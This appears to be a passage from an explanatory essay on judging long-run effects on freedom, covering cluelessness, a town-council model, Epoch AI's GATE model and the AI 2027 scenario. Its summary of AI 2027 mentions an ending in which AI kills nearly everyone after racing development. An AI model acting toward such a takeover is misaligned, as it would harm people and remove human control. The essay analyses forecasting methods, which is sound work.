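Keeping options open means keeping bad ones open too. Suppose a society keeps a dangerous technology available in case it proves useful, and there is a 1% chance each year that someone uses it to cause a catastrophe. Over 50 years, the chance of catastrophe is about 39%. The case for waiting also assumes that later decision-makers will know more and choose at least as well. If the town expected its next council to be corrupt, it might prefer to limit that council's choices.

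Some societies deliberately rule out some options to protect freedom. Germany's constitution forbids any amendment that would affect its principle of human dignity. A measure that counts options would record this as a loss, because a majority can no longer vote to abolish the protection. To avoid that result, the modeller again has to decide which options to count.

### Cluelessness

The philosopher James Lenman raised a more basic problem in 2000. He imagined a bandit in what is now southern Germany, about 100 BC, who spares a pregnant woman. Many generations later, Hitler is one of her descendants. Almost anything we do can affect who meets whom and therefore who is born. If all of an act's consequences determine whether it is right or wrong, we seem to have no idea which acts are right.

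Hilary Greaves replied in 2016 that many of these cases are harmless. The bandit had no reason to think that sparing the woman was more likely to lead to a tyrant than killing her, so the unknown effects cancel out in his reasoning. She calls this simple cluelessness. In complex cluelessness, we have reasons to expect large effects in both directions and no good way to weigh them. For example, saving children's lives may also change population size, which could have further good or bad effects.

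The council's case is complex. Suppose keeping the officers gives households that stay in town 2 extra points of freedom, but also raises taxes, which leads some households to move to a town where they have 8 fewer points. If a share *x* of households leaves, the average change is 2(1 − *x*) − 8*x*, or 2 − 10*x*. The policy increases average freedom if fewer than 20% leave and reduces it if more do. If reasonable estimates of *x* run from 5% to 35%, the council doesn't know whether keeping the officers increases freedom.

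The model has reduced the problem to one number, and the council can look for evidence about it, such as how many households left other towns after similar tax rises. But households that move may change the politics of their new town, which may then affect a third town. The modeller can add each of these effects, but the later ones are harder to estimate and may be larger, and a modeller who stops after the first can't assume that the rest cancel out.

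Simulation helps more when effects fade, like the miscount of the waiting list, or lead to a condition that nobody can escape. The hardest cases are those where effects last for centuries but keep changing. MacAskill's argument about path dependence would make some long-run effects easier to foresee, but only for someone who could tell in advance which condition would become permanent and whether it would be good.

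Robust decision making doesn't remove the problem either. A policy that does well in a million modelled futures may do badly in one the modeller left out. The council could justifiably say that the reserve limits the known dangers over the next few decades, but not that it makes the whole future better.

### GATE and AI 2027

One of the most detailed economic models of AI is GATE, which the research organisation Epoch AI released in 2025. It describes a feedback loop in which investment in computing power and research improves AI, better AI automates more tasks, and automation increases output, some of which is reinvested in AI. Users can change the assumptions and see the effect on growth, investment and the share of tasks that AI performs.

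GATE can therefore produce conditional projections, such as how much faster the economy would grow if automation required less computing power. But it doesn't measure freedom, and because it uses a single representative household, it can't show whether a few people own all the machines or whether workers keep any bargaining power.

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, is a detailed story supported by quantitative forecasts. In the story, AI companies automate their own research, and progress accelerates sharply. In one ending, the race continues and AI kills nearly everyone. In the other, developers slow down and keep control of their systems, which leaves enormous power with a small committee.

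Part of the story's speed came from an assumption about the length of the tasks that AI can complete. In one version of the timeline model, each doubling of that length takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes six months, infinitely many doublings take 6/0.1 = 60 months in total, so the length becomes infinite after five years, whatever it was at the start. A physicist who blogs as "titotal" criticised this feature in 2025. A robust analysis would also include curves in which the doubling time stays constant or increases.

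In early 2026, members of the team behind *AI 2027* graded its predictions for 2025. They found that progress on quantitative measures had been about 65% as fast as predicted, while most of the other predictions were on track. At that rate, a year of progress in the scenario takes about 18 months. This check is useful, though the team graded its own work. It covers only the first months of the scenario, so it can't show whether a slowdown would leave a committee in control.

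The endings of *AI 2027* describe who holds power, but its quantitative models cover computing power, timelines and the speed of progress, not freedom. In the work described here, the closest thing to a freedom score is Barnett and colleagues' autonomy rating, which measures readers' reactions to stories. Yet some strategists already treat freedom as a goal. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue that humanity can realise the benefits of AI only if people retain meaningful agency and there is enough international stability to make that possible.

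GATE's share of automated tasks can't fill the gap as a measure of lost control, because it doesn't show who makes the decisions. AI could do 90% of the work in the town's housing office while officers still made every final decision, or do only 10% of the work and decide who gets each home.
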